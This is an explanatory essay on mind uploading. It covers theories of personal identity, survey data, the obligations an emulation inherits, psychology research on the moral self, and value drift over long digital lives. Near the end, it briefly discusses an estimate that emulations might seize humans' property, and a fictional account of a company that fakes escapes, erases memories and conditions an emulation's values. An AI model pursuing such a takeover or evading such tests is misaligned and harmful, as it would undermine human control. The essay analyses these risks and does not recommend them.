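Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages of gradual uploading are essential. Most people would say a ship is still the same ship after its planks are replaced one at a time, but an exact duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Similarly, each new circuit in gradual uploading has to work alongside what remains of Dave's brain, whereas in instant uploading the new circuits never do. Chalmers warns that the question about the ship may be partly about how we use words, while the question about Dave seems to go deeper.

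He leans towards optimism and says he would happily choose gradual uploading, but would hesitate before destructive uploading. This caution seems right. The argument from gradual replacement is good, but it applies best to a procedure that nobody knows how to perform. Someone who undergoes a destructive scan is not awake for any of it, and the emulation might not run until years later. The gap alone needn't mean the person has died, since patients recover from deep-cooling surgery, but those patients wake up with the same brain.

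### What the main theories imply

The two arguments support opposite answers partly because philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. The table shows what the main theories imply for an accurate, conscious emulation.

| Theory | What it takes to continue | If the scan destroys the brain | If the scan spares the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | an unbroken chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and character | the person survives | unclear, because there are two candidates |
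| Closest continuer | being the later individual most closely related to the earlier one | the person survives | only the biological person is the original |
| Biological | a brain or body that stays alive | the person dies | only the biological person is the original |
| Further fact | something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul | nobody can tell | nobody can tell |
| Parfit's view | identity is unimportant, and psychological continuity is what matters | what matters continues | what matters continues in both |
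| Branching identity | psychological continuity, which can divide | the person survives | the person survives as both |

Psychological continuity is the most popular theory of personal identity among philosophers. In the 17th century John Locke imagined a prince's mind, with all its memories, entering the body of a cobbler. He thought everyone would see that the person in the cobbler's body was now the prince, and accountable only for what the prince had done. An emulation seems similar, except that the new body is a computer.

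But a computer file is easy to copy. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson imagines the same scan being loaded into two computers. Both emulations are psychologically continuous with the original in the same way, so nothing could make one of them the original and not the other. They can't both be the original, because they are two people and the original was one.

Supporters of the theory usually add a rule that a person survives only if there is no branching. Olson considers the rule arbitrary, because a second computer has no effect on the first, so switching it on should not end someone's life. Taken strictly, the rule also means that an otherwise harmless scan would kill the person in the scanner, since it would produce a second continuation of that person. Olson points out that if Martians were secretly copying his mind now, the rule would imply that he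 ceases to exist, though nobody would notice.

The closest-continuer theory avoids this result because the person who walks out of the scanner has the same body as before and is therefore closer to the original than the emulation is. But the theory makes survival as an emulation depend, oddly, on what other people do. A woman might live on as an emulation if the technicians destroyed her brain, but not if they left it intact.

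Olson himself holds the biological view that people are animals. He thinks the problem with copies is a symptom of a more basic one. A material thing can change all its parts over time, as a human body does, but not all at once. Nobody can send a shoe by telegraph, because moving a shoe requires moving some of its matter. Uploading sends only information, so the animal stays behind in the scanner, alive or dead. The same applies if we are brains, because no computer was ever three pounds of soft tissue.

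Animalists believe that each of us is a human animal. People who reject this view often appeal to transplants. If a surgeon moved Dave's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into another body, most people would expect Dave to wake up in that body. An animalist would have to say that he stayed behind in the old one, breathing but unconscious. This is a serious objection to animalism, but it does little to show that a person could survive uploading, because the surgeon moved living tissue and the example also fits the view that we are brains.

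Olson's argument is weaker against gradual uploading. He admits that gradual uploading largely avoids the problems about copies, but he doubts that anyone would accept it while rejecting all-at-once uploading, because the difference is hard to explain. Yet his own principle, that a material thing can change its parts bit by bit but not all together, offers an explanation. Perhaps a person could survive 100 monthly operations but not a scan. An animalist could still say that a thing without living parts is no longer an animal, so this possibility is more useful to someone who thinks we are material things of another kind.

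Further-fact theorists believe that identity depends on something beyond the body and the mind's contents. If that something is a soul, it might or might not move to the computer, and no fidelity test could detect whether it had. The theory may be true, but it gives no guidance to someone considering uploading.

### If identity is not what matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we worry too much about identity. People can live with half a brain, and surgeons sometimes remove a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy. So if a surgeon moved one half of Dave's brain into a new body and destroyed the other half, Dave would apparently survive. If the surgeon moved both halves into separate bodies, there would be two people, and neither could be identical to Dave. Yet each would have everything that the single survivor had. It would be strange to consider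 the second outcome as bad as death when the only difference is that both halves survived.

Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, which consists of psychological connections such as memory, intention and character. This relation can hold between one person now and two people later. On his view, someone facing a destructive scan should ask how much of her psychology will continue, and needn't ask whether the emulation will be her.

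Parfit described a man who will die of heart failure within a few days but has a healthy replica on Mars. Parfit thought the man should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in that position would probably still be terrified. Parfit could say that their fear comes from a mistaken belief about what they are, but the fear is also some evidence that people care about more than having their psychology continue somewhere.

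Supporters of branching identity think that identity matters but can divide. They argue that if half a brain is enough for a person to continue, then each of two halves can continue the same person, and so can a brain and an emulation. On this view, both are the same person as the original at the moment of copying and become increasingly different people afterwards. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, on the Carboncopies Foundation's website, defends this view against the common objection that the original stream of consciousness plainly stays in its own brain, so the stream in the computer must be a new one with no special link to the person. The article replies that the stream itself branches.

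Branching identity is a natural way to describe what each of the two would feel, since both would remember walking into the laboratory. But those memories can't show whether it is true, because both would have them even if one stream had started from nothing. Branching identity also requires either giving up the ordinary rule that if a is b and a is c, then b is c, or using "same person" in a special sense. The second option is hard to distinguish from Parfit's view that a person can survive as two people without being identical to either.

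Branching identity gives a reason to prefer a destructive scan, because sparing the brain would leave a biological branch that will still grow old and die. If the scan destroys the brain, the only branch is the digital one. This argument will not appeal to anyone who imagines waking up after the scan and being told that their brain is about to be destroyed.

### Treating a person as a program

Some advocates of uploading avoid the question of what moves from brain to computer by saying that a person is a pattern, or a program that the brain happens to run. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts even though the water constantly changes. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls this view patternism and objects to it in an extract from her book *Artificial You* (2019) that appeared in Nautilus.

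Her main example is Robert Sawyer's science-fiction novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when a doctor tells him he can come out, he realises with horror that he is still the man with the tumour. The android has the same pattern as Jake, so patternism implies that both are Jake. Schneider says they are no more the same person than identical twins are, so having the right pattern can't be enough.

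She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake walks from the scanner to the spaceship that takes him into exile on the moon. If Jake were the android, he would have had to jump instantly from one place to another. She concludes that, with this added requirement, uploading can provide a replacement for someone but can't save them.

Schneider's example is convincing against the claim that having the same pattern is enough to be the same person. Her requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time is less secure, because someone who believes in psychological continuity would deny it. The requirement also seems to allow a person to survive having their neurons replaced one at a time inside the skull, since their path would remain continuous.

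A patternist could accept that Jake and the android are both Jake in the way that two printed volumes are both *Moby-Dick*. Olson admits that this would solve the problem of copies, because there would be one person in two places. But such a pattern is an abstract thing, like a number. It doesn't change or do anything, whereas people fall asleep, lose their tempers and apologise. If the patternist says instead that a person is one particular instance of the pattern, Olson agrees, but the patternist still hasn't explained how that instance gets from a brain into a computer.

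The philosopher Jonah Goldwater reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*. He argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. The leading theories of identity treat minds as particular things, so he thinks they are incompatible with uploading and that Chalmers's defence of it is unsound.

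Olson thinks the best defence of uploading may be the theory that a person is made up of stages at different times, and that any set of stages makes up an object. Dave's stages until midnight and a computer's stages after midnight would then make up one object. But that object would exist even if nobody uploaded Dave, so the theory makes it far too easy to "move" into a computer. Its supporters would still need to explain why only some of these objects are people, and psychological continuity is the obvious candidate.

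### What philosophers believe

Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked 931 professional philosophers whether a person would survive a teletransporter that destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. The survey didn't mention uploading. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 31% towards death. The rest were undecided, were unfamiliar with the question or held some other view. Those who held a psychological theory of identity favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those who held a biological theory favoured death by 70% to 12%. Supporters of a further-fact view were more divided, with 33% for survival and 47% for death.

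PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 show that, of the 1,016 philosophers who answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27% accepted or leaned towards survival, 54% accepted or leaned towards death, and 19% gave other answers. Philosophers were less pessimistic about the teletransporter, with 35% for survival and 40% for death. PhilPapers warns against comparing these figures with those from 2009, because the 2020 survey covered a broader group of philosophers and counted answers differently.

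The 2020 survey also found that 44% favoured a psychological theory of identity, 19% a biological theory and 15% a further-fact view. The 27% who thought that people survive uploading are fewer than one might expect if survival depended only on psychological continuity. Doubts about consciousness probably explain some of the difference, because a philosopher who thinks that computers can't feel anything would choose "death" whatever her theory of identity. The question also didn't specify whether the replacement was gradual or sudden, and Chalmers would be more confident about one case than the other.

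Most of the philosophers who answered the question about uploading had chosen to answer extra questions, and many don't specialise in personal identity. Their answers are still relevant to anyone who expects to survive a destructive scan, because a majority of them think a person would not survive one.

### Promises, debts and guilt

Suppose Helen's friend Frank has Parkinson's disease. She has promised to look after him when he can no longer manage alone, and she owes him £5,000. Years ago she scraped a neighbour's car and let Frank take the blame, and he still doesn't know she did it.

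Technicians then scan Helen's brain, destroying it, and start an emulation. It remembers the promise, the loan and the car, and feels about each of them as Helen did. If the emulation is Helen, it owes Frank everything she owed him. If it isn't, each of the three obligations needs a separate answer.

The debt is the easiest to settle, because it doesn't depend on identity. When someone dies, her debts usually come out of whatever she left, and her heirs get the rest. If the emulation inherits Helen's savings, Frank should get his £5,000 first.

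A promise of personal care is different. If Helen had died, Frank couldn't expect her sister to come and nurse him. So if the emulation is a new person, it has made no promise to him. It would very likely help him anyway, because it shares Helen's values and cares about Frank. If it stopped coming after a month, he could call it unkind, but he couldn't accuse it of breaking its word.

The emulation might soon acquire an obligation of its own. If it uses Helen's name, takes her place among her friends and lets Frank turn down a room in a care home because he is relying on it, it can't fairly claim later that it was never Helen and so isn't bound by her commitments.

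An heir can't inherit guilt. Helen's sister could inherit her car, but she wouldn't become responsible for the scrape. If the emulation isn't Helen, it would feel guilty about something it never did. But it would still know that Frank was innocent, and anyone who knows that has a reason to tell the neighbour.

The emulation could thus keep all of Helen's values and still be mistaken about what it owes. Helen believed that people should keep their own promises and make up for their own wrongs. The emulation would believe this too, but if it isn't Helen, it didn't make her promises or commit her wrongs.

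Now suppose that the scan leaves Helen unharmed, so that there are two candidates. Most of the theories imply that the biological Helen is still Helen, and she still has to look after Frank. She can't send the emulation instead, because she can't transfer her promise without Frank's agreement. In *Mindscan*, the customers sign contracts that give their possessions to the android and leave the originals without a legal identity. A contract like that could settle who gets Helen's flat, but it couldn't transfer her promise unless Frank agreed to it. Also, an emulation in a data centre can keep Frank company by telephone but can't help him out of the bath.

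Parfit's view and branching identity give the emulation a much stronger claim to Helen's life. Chalmers notes that if Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, it is awkward to say that only one of them has his rights. The same goes for obligations. But if both Helens are bound, Frank still isn't entitled to twice as much care, or to £10,000. When a couple takes out a joint loan, the bank can usually demand the whole sum from either of them but can collect it only once. The two Helens could owe Frank his care on similar terms, so that if one provided it, the other would no longer owe it.

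*Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* connects an account of identity that permits branching to legal and moral responsibility. It uses the distinction between a type, such as the letter A, and its tokens, the individual As on a page. If responsibility belongs to the type, then when Helen wrongs Frank and later branches into two, both Helens should apologise to him. Each can bear the full blame, just as two burglars who rob a house together are each guilty of the whole burglary. Punishment is harder, because fining each Helen £200 would collect £400 for a £200 offence, while fining only one would let the other escape for no good reason.

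The rule against branching has its worst results if the technicians destroy Helen's brain and start two emulations. Under the rule, neither would be Helen, so neither would owe Frank anything or be to blame for the car. A fraudster whose single copy would have gone to prison could avoid this by paying for two copies. It makes more sense to hold both copies responsible, because each remembers committing the fraud and has the intentions and character that led to it. That is close to Parfit's view, and a court could adopt it without deciding whether either copy was numerically identical to the fraudster.

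Care for a friend needs a more personal arrangement. Before the scan, Helen could ask Frank whether he would accept an emulation in her place, and if so, which one. He might agree, release her from the promise, or ask her to wait until he no longer needed her.

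## Does a change of moral character make someone a different person?

Philosophers who think that identity depends on psychology have usually stressed memory. Some psychologists now argue that ordinary people consider moral traits, such as honesty and empathy, more important to who someone is than memories, intelligence or tastes. This is called the essential-moral-self hypothesis.

The hypothesis is about what people believe, so it could be true even if those beliefs are wrong. It matters for uploading because an emulation has to live among people who knew the original. If the hypothesis is right, Frank would see an emulation as a stranger if it remembered everything Helen ever did but had lost her conscience, but he would still see it as Helen if it had forgotten half her life and was as honest and kind as ever.

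### Imagined changes

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, tested the idea in five online experiments with American volunteers. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who needs new brain tissue after a car crash. In one version he thinks and acts as he did before. In the others he loses the ability to recognise objects, all his desires, his memories of life before the accident, or his conscience, so that he can't tell right from wrong and doesn't care when others suffer. Participants rated the statement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

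The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed and 2.7 when Jim couldn't recognise objects. It was 3.7 both when he lost his memories and when he lost his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience. Only the last figure is on the "not Jim" side of the neutral point, and not by much.

In the second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, personality traits 52%, and desires, memories and perception about 40% each. Scores for different kinds of memory varied widely. Losing memories of commuting to work scored 22%, cherished memories of time with one's parents 53%, and traumatic memories 66%, which was higher than ten of the twelve moral traits. The low average for memory depends partly on which memories the researchers chose. They think memories matter mainly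 because of their links to other people. For example, losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for celebrities.

Moral traits also mattered most in two more experiments, about souls and reincarnation. In the fifth experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter who the friend was. Moral changes averaged 62%, personality changes 45% and memory changes 36%. The changes participants considered rarer seemed to matter slightly less, which suggests they weren't just reacting to how unusual a moral change is.

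### Relatives of real patients

Brain diseases allow a more realistic test. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 relatives and friends of patients through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which affects conduct more than memory, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement and so served as a comparison. About three-quarters of the participants were the patient's spouse or partner. On average, participants had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

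The table shows their average answers to four questions about identity and one about daily life.

| Question and scale | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1–5) | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Is the patient the same person underneath? (1–5) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| How deep are the changes? (0–100) | 54 | 75 | 81 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1–4) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
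| How much has the illness impaired daily functioning? (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Frontotemporal dementia disrupted perceived identity the most, and ALS the least. But the two dementias differed by only about half a standard deviation, much less than either differed from ALS. The three diseases impaired daily life to a similar degree, so severity doesn't explain these differences.

Participants had also rated how far the patient had changed on 64 traits. Strohminger and Nichols combined the 15 most moral ones, such as honesty and compassion, into one measure, and the 15 least moral, such as curiosity and humour, into another. They then estimated how well each measure predicted perceived identity change, holding constant the other measure, memory loss, language loss (aphasia), difficulty with movements, depression and length of illness.

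They reported each effect as a standardised coefficient, β, the number of standard deviations by which perceived identity shifts when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. For moral change, β was 0.73. Aphasia had a weak effect, at 0.15. No other predictor had a measurable effect, including memory loss (−0.03) and changes in the nonmoral traits (−0.01). The whole model accounted for 65% of the variation in perceived identity.

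The result held within each form of dementia. Among relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, a measure based on symptoms such as antisocial behaviour and reduced empathy had a β of 0.80. Among relatives of Alzheimer's patients, moral change was still the only significant predictor, with a β between 0.5 and 0.6.

The evidence that memory doesn't matter is weaker. In the Alzheimer's group, memory loss had a β of 0.28. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but the effect could be real and 114 people too few to confirm it. The main model also used one rating of memory loss but 15 of moral change, and a cruder measure tends to make an effect look smaller. It seems safe to say that moral change matters more to relatives than memory loss does, but memory loss may matter too.

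The study has other weaknesses. People who join an online support group and finish a long unpaid survey may be unusually distressed or devoted, and 21% of those who started dropped out. Most participants were women, and most patients were men. More seriously, the same person rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity. An exhausted wife who feels that her husband is no longer the same person may also rate him lower on loyalty and gratitude. A stronger study would have had someone else, such as a nurse, rate the patient's conduct.

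### A changed person or another person?

In *Nothing Personal* (2018), the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that many of these experiments confuse similarity with identity. Participants who say that Jim is no longer the same person may only mean that he has become very unlike his old self, as a woman usually does when she says that her husband isn't the man she married. They would presumably still think that Jim owes his old debts and can use his old passport.

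Later research has mostly supported this objection. In *One but not the same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022) re-examined the 2014 findings in two preregistered studies (they fixed their plans before collecting data) and concluded that the objection was justified.

Lithuanian is useful for testing this because it has separate phrases for two kinds of sameness. *Tas pats* means the very same individual, and *toks pats* means the same in kind. Strohminger and Nichols used this distinction in a study with the philosopher Vilius Dranseika, which INCET, an ethics centre in Kraków, announced in *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*. They found that people who call a morally altered person dramatically different mean that he has changed in kind but is still the same individual. This is strong evidence for the objection, especially since Strohminger and Nichols had proposed the original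 hypothesis.

Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) tried to answer the objection in *The moral self and moral duties* by asking participants about duties. People have special duties to their mother because of who she is, and a new hair colour or job doesn't cancel them. If participants only mean that someone has become dissimilar when they call her a different person, they should feel the same duties towards her as before, but if they think she is no longer the same person, they should feel fewer.

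The participants were Americans recruited online. Each chose someone close to them and imagined that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. Depending on the version of the scenario, both patients were then psychologically unchanged, had lost all their memories, or had lost their consciences. In the first experiment, with 290 people, there was only enough medicine to save one patient. In the second, with 288, participants could take a patient home and care for them until death.

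| What both patients lost | Experiment 1: neither is my loved one | Experiment 1: save neither | Experiment 2: neither is my loved one | Experiment 2: care for neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 7% | 26% | 16% |
| All their memories | 32% | 5% | 31% | 28% |
| Their conscience | 40% | 23% | 33% | 32% |

The first experiment went roughly as Everett and colleagues had predicted. Participants were much more willing to let both patients die if the patients had lost their consciences than if they had lost their memories. In the second experiment, which was preregistered, the three groups didn't differ in their judgements of identity. Participants felt less obliged to care for a patient who had changed, but losing memories reduced this sense of duty as much as losing morals did. Everett and colleagues call the failure surprising and can't explain it.

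Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. A man might decline to save his brother because the brother now enjoys the thought of people being tortured, while having no doubt that the man is still his brother. In every group, most participants still chose to save or care for the patient with their loved one's brain.

In another defense of the hypothesis, De Freitas and other psychologists (2018) say that the simplest reading of all the findings is that people regard moral goodness as the quality that defines a person, so that removing it removes the person. Everett and colleagues add that similarity and identity are hard to separate on theories like Parfit's, where what matters is how much of someone's psychology continues. Gligorov and Langston go further and argue that a self needs only enough similarity from one stage to the next to continue. On their view, a doctor deciding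 whether to follow instructions that a patient wrote before developing dementia should ask whether the patient is still similar enough to the person who wrote them.

These arguments give good reasons to care about moral similarity, but they don't show that the participants were judging numerical identity, and the Lithuanian result suggests they usually weren't.

### Improvement and decline

Phineas Gage was an American railway worker who survived an iron rod through his brain in 1848. His friends reportedly said his temper was so much worse afterwards that he was "no longer Gage". Historians dispute the details, but philosophers often use the story to argue that any large enough change makes someone a different person.

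In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) had half of his 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who becomes cruel, and the other half about a cruel Phineas who becomes kind. Participants then rated whether they agreed more with Art, who thinks Phineas is the same person but has changed, or with Bart, who thinks the original Phineas no longer exists and someone else has taken his place. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart), the average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he got better.

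The change is equally large in both stories, so its size can't explain the gap. Both averages are still on Art's side of the midpoint, 4. Participants were a little less sure that the cruel man was Phineas, but on the whole they thought he was.

Tobia found a similar gap with a story of Parfit's. A young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks her to when he is older. Participants were less inclined to treat the older man as the same person, free to release her from the promise, when he had lost his socialist ideals than when he had gained them (3.63 against 2.85). Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports a third experiment, in which a man asks scientists to destroy personal data he gave them before a brain injury.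 Participants were less willing to let him do it if the injury had made him cruel than if it had made him kind (3.80 against 2.77).

Tobia reports that other researchers have found the same asymmetry in people's judgements about themselves, and even about countries and bands. One likely explanation is that people believe everyone has a good "true self" beneath their behaviour. Strohminger and her co-authors (2017) say that this belief appears across cultures, and that people apply it to others as well as to themselves. It would explain why a man seems to become more himself when he changes from cruel to kind, and less himself when he changes from kind to cruel.

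The asymmetry is a matter of degree. *The essential moral self* found large effects for both good and bad traits, and *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral improvement and moral decline both disrupt perceived identity more than memory loss does. In the same research, people who scored higher on a test of psychopathic traits gave moral change less extra weight, and sometimes none.

People also disagree about what counts as an improvement. A socialist and a landowner would probably give opposite answers about the Russian. If an emulated woman lost her religious faith, her devout sister might mourn the person she used to be, while her atheist brother might think her true self had emerged.

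These stories leave out whether the changed person approves of the change. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, Jennifer Rowe suggests that people might be more willing to see Gage as the same person if he consciously embraced his new character. But an emulation with a damaged conscience might embrace the damage.

### Judging an emulation

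Surveys can't show whether Helen would survive uploading. If she is an animal, as Olson believes, she dies in the scanner even if Frank grows fond of the emulation. Everett and colleagues say that their participants could be mistaken about identity. Tobia's results give a reason to distrust such judgements, because on most theories survival doesn't depend on whether someone changed for the better. The results also cast doubt on philosophers' intuitions about stories like Gage's, which may partly reflect dislike of the man he became.

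The surveys are more useful to someone who accepts Parfit's view, which sets no fixed weights for memory and character. They suggest that most people would give moral character a lot of weight, but most of their questions were about other people. Strohminger and Nichols suspect that losing one's memories feels worse than it looks to friends, so a person considering uploading might reasonably give memory more weight than her family would.

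The experiments offer suggestive but indirect evidence about how families would treat an emulation, since none of them involved one. The closest is the body switch, in which 18% and 26% of participants said neither patient was their loved one, even when the mind was unchanged and the original brain had survived. A destructive scan removes the brain as well as the body, so some relatives would probably reject even a perfect emulation.

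They would be more likely to do so if the original were still alive. *Is personal identity intransitive?* reports that most people don't judge one person to be two individuals at once if they have any reason to favour one of them, and a living body is a fairly good reason to favour the original.

If a family accepted an emulation at first, its moral conduct would probably matter most to whether they kept accepting it. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people see a bigger change of identity when they expect a change to affect relationships. In the dementia study, moral change also predicted how far relationships with patients had deteriorated, and perceived identity change statistically accounted for the whole effect. Strohminger and Nichols found weaker effects when they treated the failing relationship as the cause, but a single survey can't establish which came first. Becoming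 selfish would probably harm an emulation's relationships more than forgetting a holiday would. The small effect of aphasia suggests that odd or halting speech might also harm them a little.

Relatives would be better at noticing copying errors that made a person morally worse than errors that made the person better. If the engineers' mistakes made a harsh father gentle, his children might say he had become his real self at last, and nobody would report a fault. If the mistakes made him slightly harsher, the children might say the company had sent back someone else. So a family's acceptance is a poor test of fidelity, and a company that wanted satisfied customers would have a motive to make its emulations nicer than the people it scanned.

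Families may never settle on one answer. Urminsky and Bartels point out that someone whose grandmother has lost much of her mind can say both that they lost her long ago and that they visited her today, without feeling inconsistent. Similarly, Frank might say that Helen died in March and then that she is on the phone.

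## Would the values last through a long digital life?

Suppose the engineers copy Helen perfectly, so that her emulation starts with exactly her values. A century later, it might have quite different ones. Value drift is gradual change in a mind's values that it did not choose and might not have endorsed beforehand. Living people's values drift too, so it is fairer to compare the emulation's drift with how much Helen's own values would have changed in the same length of life than to expect no drift.

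### How much people's values change

Psychologists usually measure values by asking people how important they find ideals such as security, success or caring for others. They have rarely followed the same adults for long. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* lists only two earlier projects that took a true lifespan approach, one Dutch and one German.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 people in the Dutch project for 12 years. The correlation between people's first and last scores on a value averaged 0.44, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank and 0 would mean that the first score didn't help predict the last. Much of the apparent change must be noise in the answers, because the correlation was only 0.53 even between neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart.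 Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 to correct for this noise gives a rough figure of 0.83 for the stability of the values themselves over 12 years, or somewhat less if people really changed between neighbouring surveys.

Moral judgements fluctuate even over a week. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then gave them the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. People changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of the ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

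The German project covered up to 26 years. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found that all the values they measured kept changing until about age 40. As people aged, they cared more about helping others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. Most people would probably call at least some of this an improvement. Leijen and colleagues also found that values changed most among the young and, on average, not at all in the oldest generation.

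The values people hold most strongly tend to last best. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55 overall, but 0.77 among people who rated a value fairly highly (around the 80th percentile). Caring for the people close to them was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.50 among those who rated it that highly. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms push people to behave kindly however much they value kindness. If so, an emulation's kindness might depend heavily on the society it joined.

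People also seem to underestimate how much their values will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults to rate ten of their current values, and then to rate the same values either as they had been ten years earlier or as they would be ten years later. People predicted less change for the coming decade than people ten years older remembered from the same decade of life. The standardised effect was −0.46 overall and −0.34 among those aged 50 and over, so age and experience only partly corrected the mistake.

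Critics doubt that people really underestimate how much they will change. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories of their past selves. They can partly answer this for personality, because another survey had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between those two tests was 0.52. People's memories of their own change implied almost the same figure, 0.51, while their predictions implied less change, at 0.65. Nobody made the same check for values.

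The journalist David Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Someone who expects to change, but doesn't know whether she will care more or less about success, does best to predict no change. But when Quoidbach and colleagues directly asked 1,163 people how much they would change "as a person", they again predicted less change than other people remembered. So Helen would probably underestimate how far her emulation would drift, though it is hard to say by how much.

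### A hundred years in twenty

An emulation running at five times normal speed would live 100 years in 20 calendar years. Frank would be 20 years older, and the Helen he telephoned would have lived longer since the scan than most people live in total. Hanson expects much higher speeds. He estimated on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that a typical emulation would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human, experience a century in a month, and then need to retire.

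No psychologist has followed anyone's values for a century. If the rough figure of 0.83 applied to every 12 years in turn, the correlation after 100 years would be about 0.2, and Helen's original priorities would only weakly predict her emulation's. That estimate is probably too low, because older people's values change less. But nobody knows whether this is because they have settled their views or because their brains and lives have become less flexible. If an emulation kept the brain of a 30-year-old, its values might keep changing as much as a 30-year-old's do.

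Unlikely changes also have more chances to happen over a long life. On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing everything that biological humans own. Over about 100 generations, which could pass in a single calendar year at Hanson's speeds, the chance rises to around 40%. Hanson replied that he could offer reasonable hope but few guarantees. Caplan's calculation assumes a constant risk, but a society might become safer as its institutions matured. Even so, a rate of change too small to worry a human family could matter a great deal to a fast emulation.

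### New surroundings and needs

Leijen and colleagues cite three likely causes of value change in adults: events such as wars and pandemics, physical decline, and personal milestones such as marriage or retirement. An emulation might never decline physically. If frailty is part of why older people care more about security, an emulation aged 150 might take risks that older biological people would avoid.

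Death would also mean something different to an emulation. According to *The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book about a society of emulations, emulations could afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of their own time. An emulation killed in an accident would then lose at most five minutes of memory. Brave acts would risk less, and an emulation might find it harder to understand why Frank is afraid of an operation.

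The evidence on how much new surroundings change people's values is mixed. Lake and colleagues cite studies that found changes in values after emigration, other major life events and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. But *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement* surveyed people before the pandemic and again in the spring of 2020, and found no effect on how strongly they endorsed basic moral principles. A few weeks of a pandemic are a poor guide to decades without a body. Emigration is probably a better comparison, although emigrants still get hungry and grow old.

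### Small errors that accumulate

A copy can be perfect on the first day and still run on slightly wrong update rules. The damage depends on whether the resulting errors cancel out. Suppose faulty rules weaken Helen's response to other people's distress by 0.1% every month. Nobody would notice for years, but after 100 lived years, or 1,200 months, only about 30% of the response would remain. If the monthly errors were the same size but randomly strengthened or weakened the response, they would typically add up to a change of about 3.5%.

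A biological brain has mechanisms that help return it to normal, and other people can also correct changes in someone's behaviour. If Helen became cold, Frank would complain and she might make an effort to be warmer. An emulation of Helen could benefit from the first kind of correction if the engineers had copied the brain's mechanisms accurately, and from the second if it still cared what Frank thought. The second would weaken if drift made the emulation care less about his opinion.

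### Editing from outside

Whoever controls the computer can change an emulation's values much faster than drift can. In the LessWrong post *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley warns that torture and mind control would be far more effective in a virtual world. He also suggests that society might require emulations with unusual powers to accept changes that make them care more about others, because a copied human is as self-interested as the original. A dictator or a cautious government could therefore use the same tools. In his book, Hanson predicts that most emulations will fear the theft of their minds, partly because a thief could torture or enslave them.

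*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes such editing through a fictional emulation called Emma. She is a composite of thousands of brains rather than a copy of one person, but a company could treat Helen's emulation the same way. In the story, a company tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory of it and adjusts her brain if it dislikes the result. It induces stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. By the end she holds the company's values deeply, and they feel like her own. The company also makes her averse to reflecting on them.

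That aversion is the most worrying part of the story. Unlike someone whose employer pressures her into behaving badly, Emma cannot go home, think it over and feel ashamed. If asked whether she endorsed her values, she would sincerely say yes.

### Selection among copies

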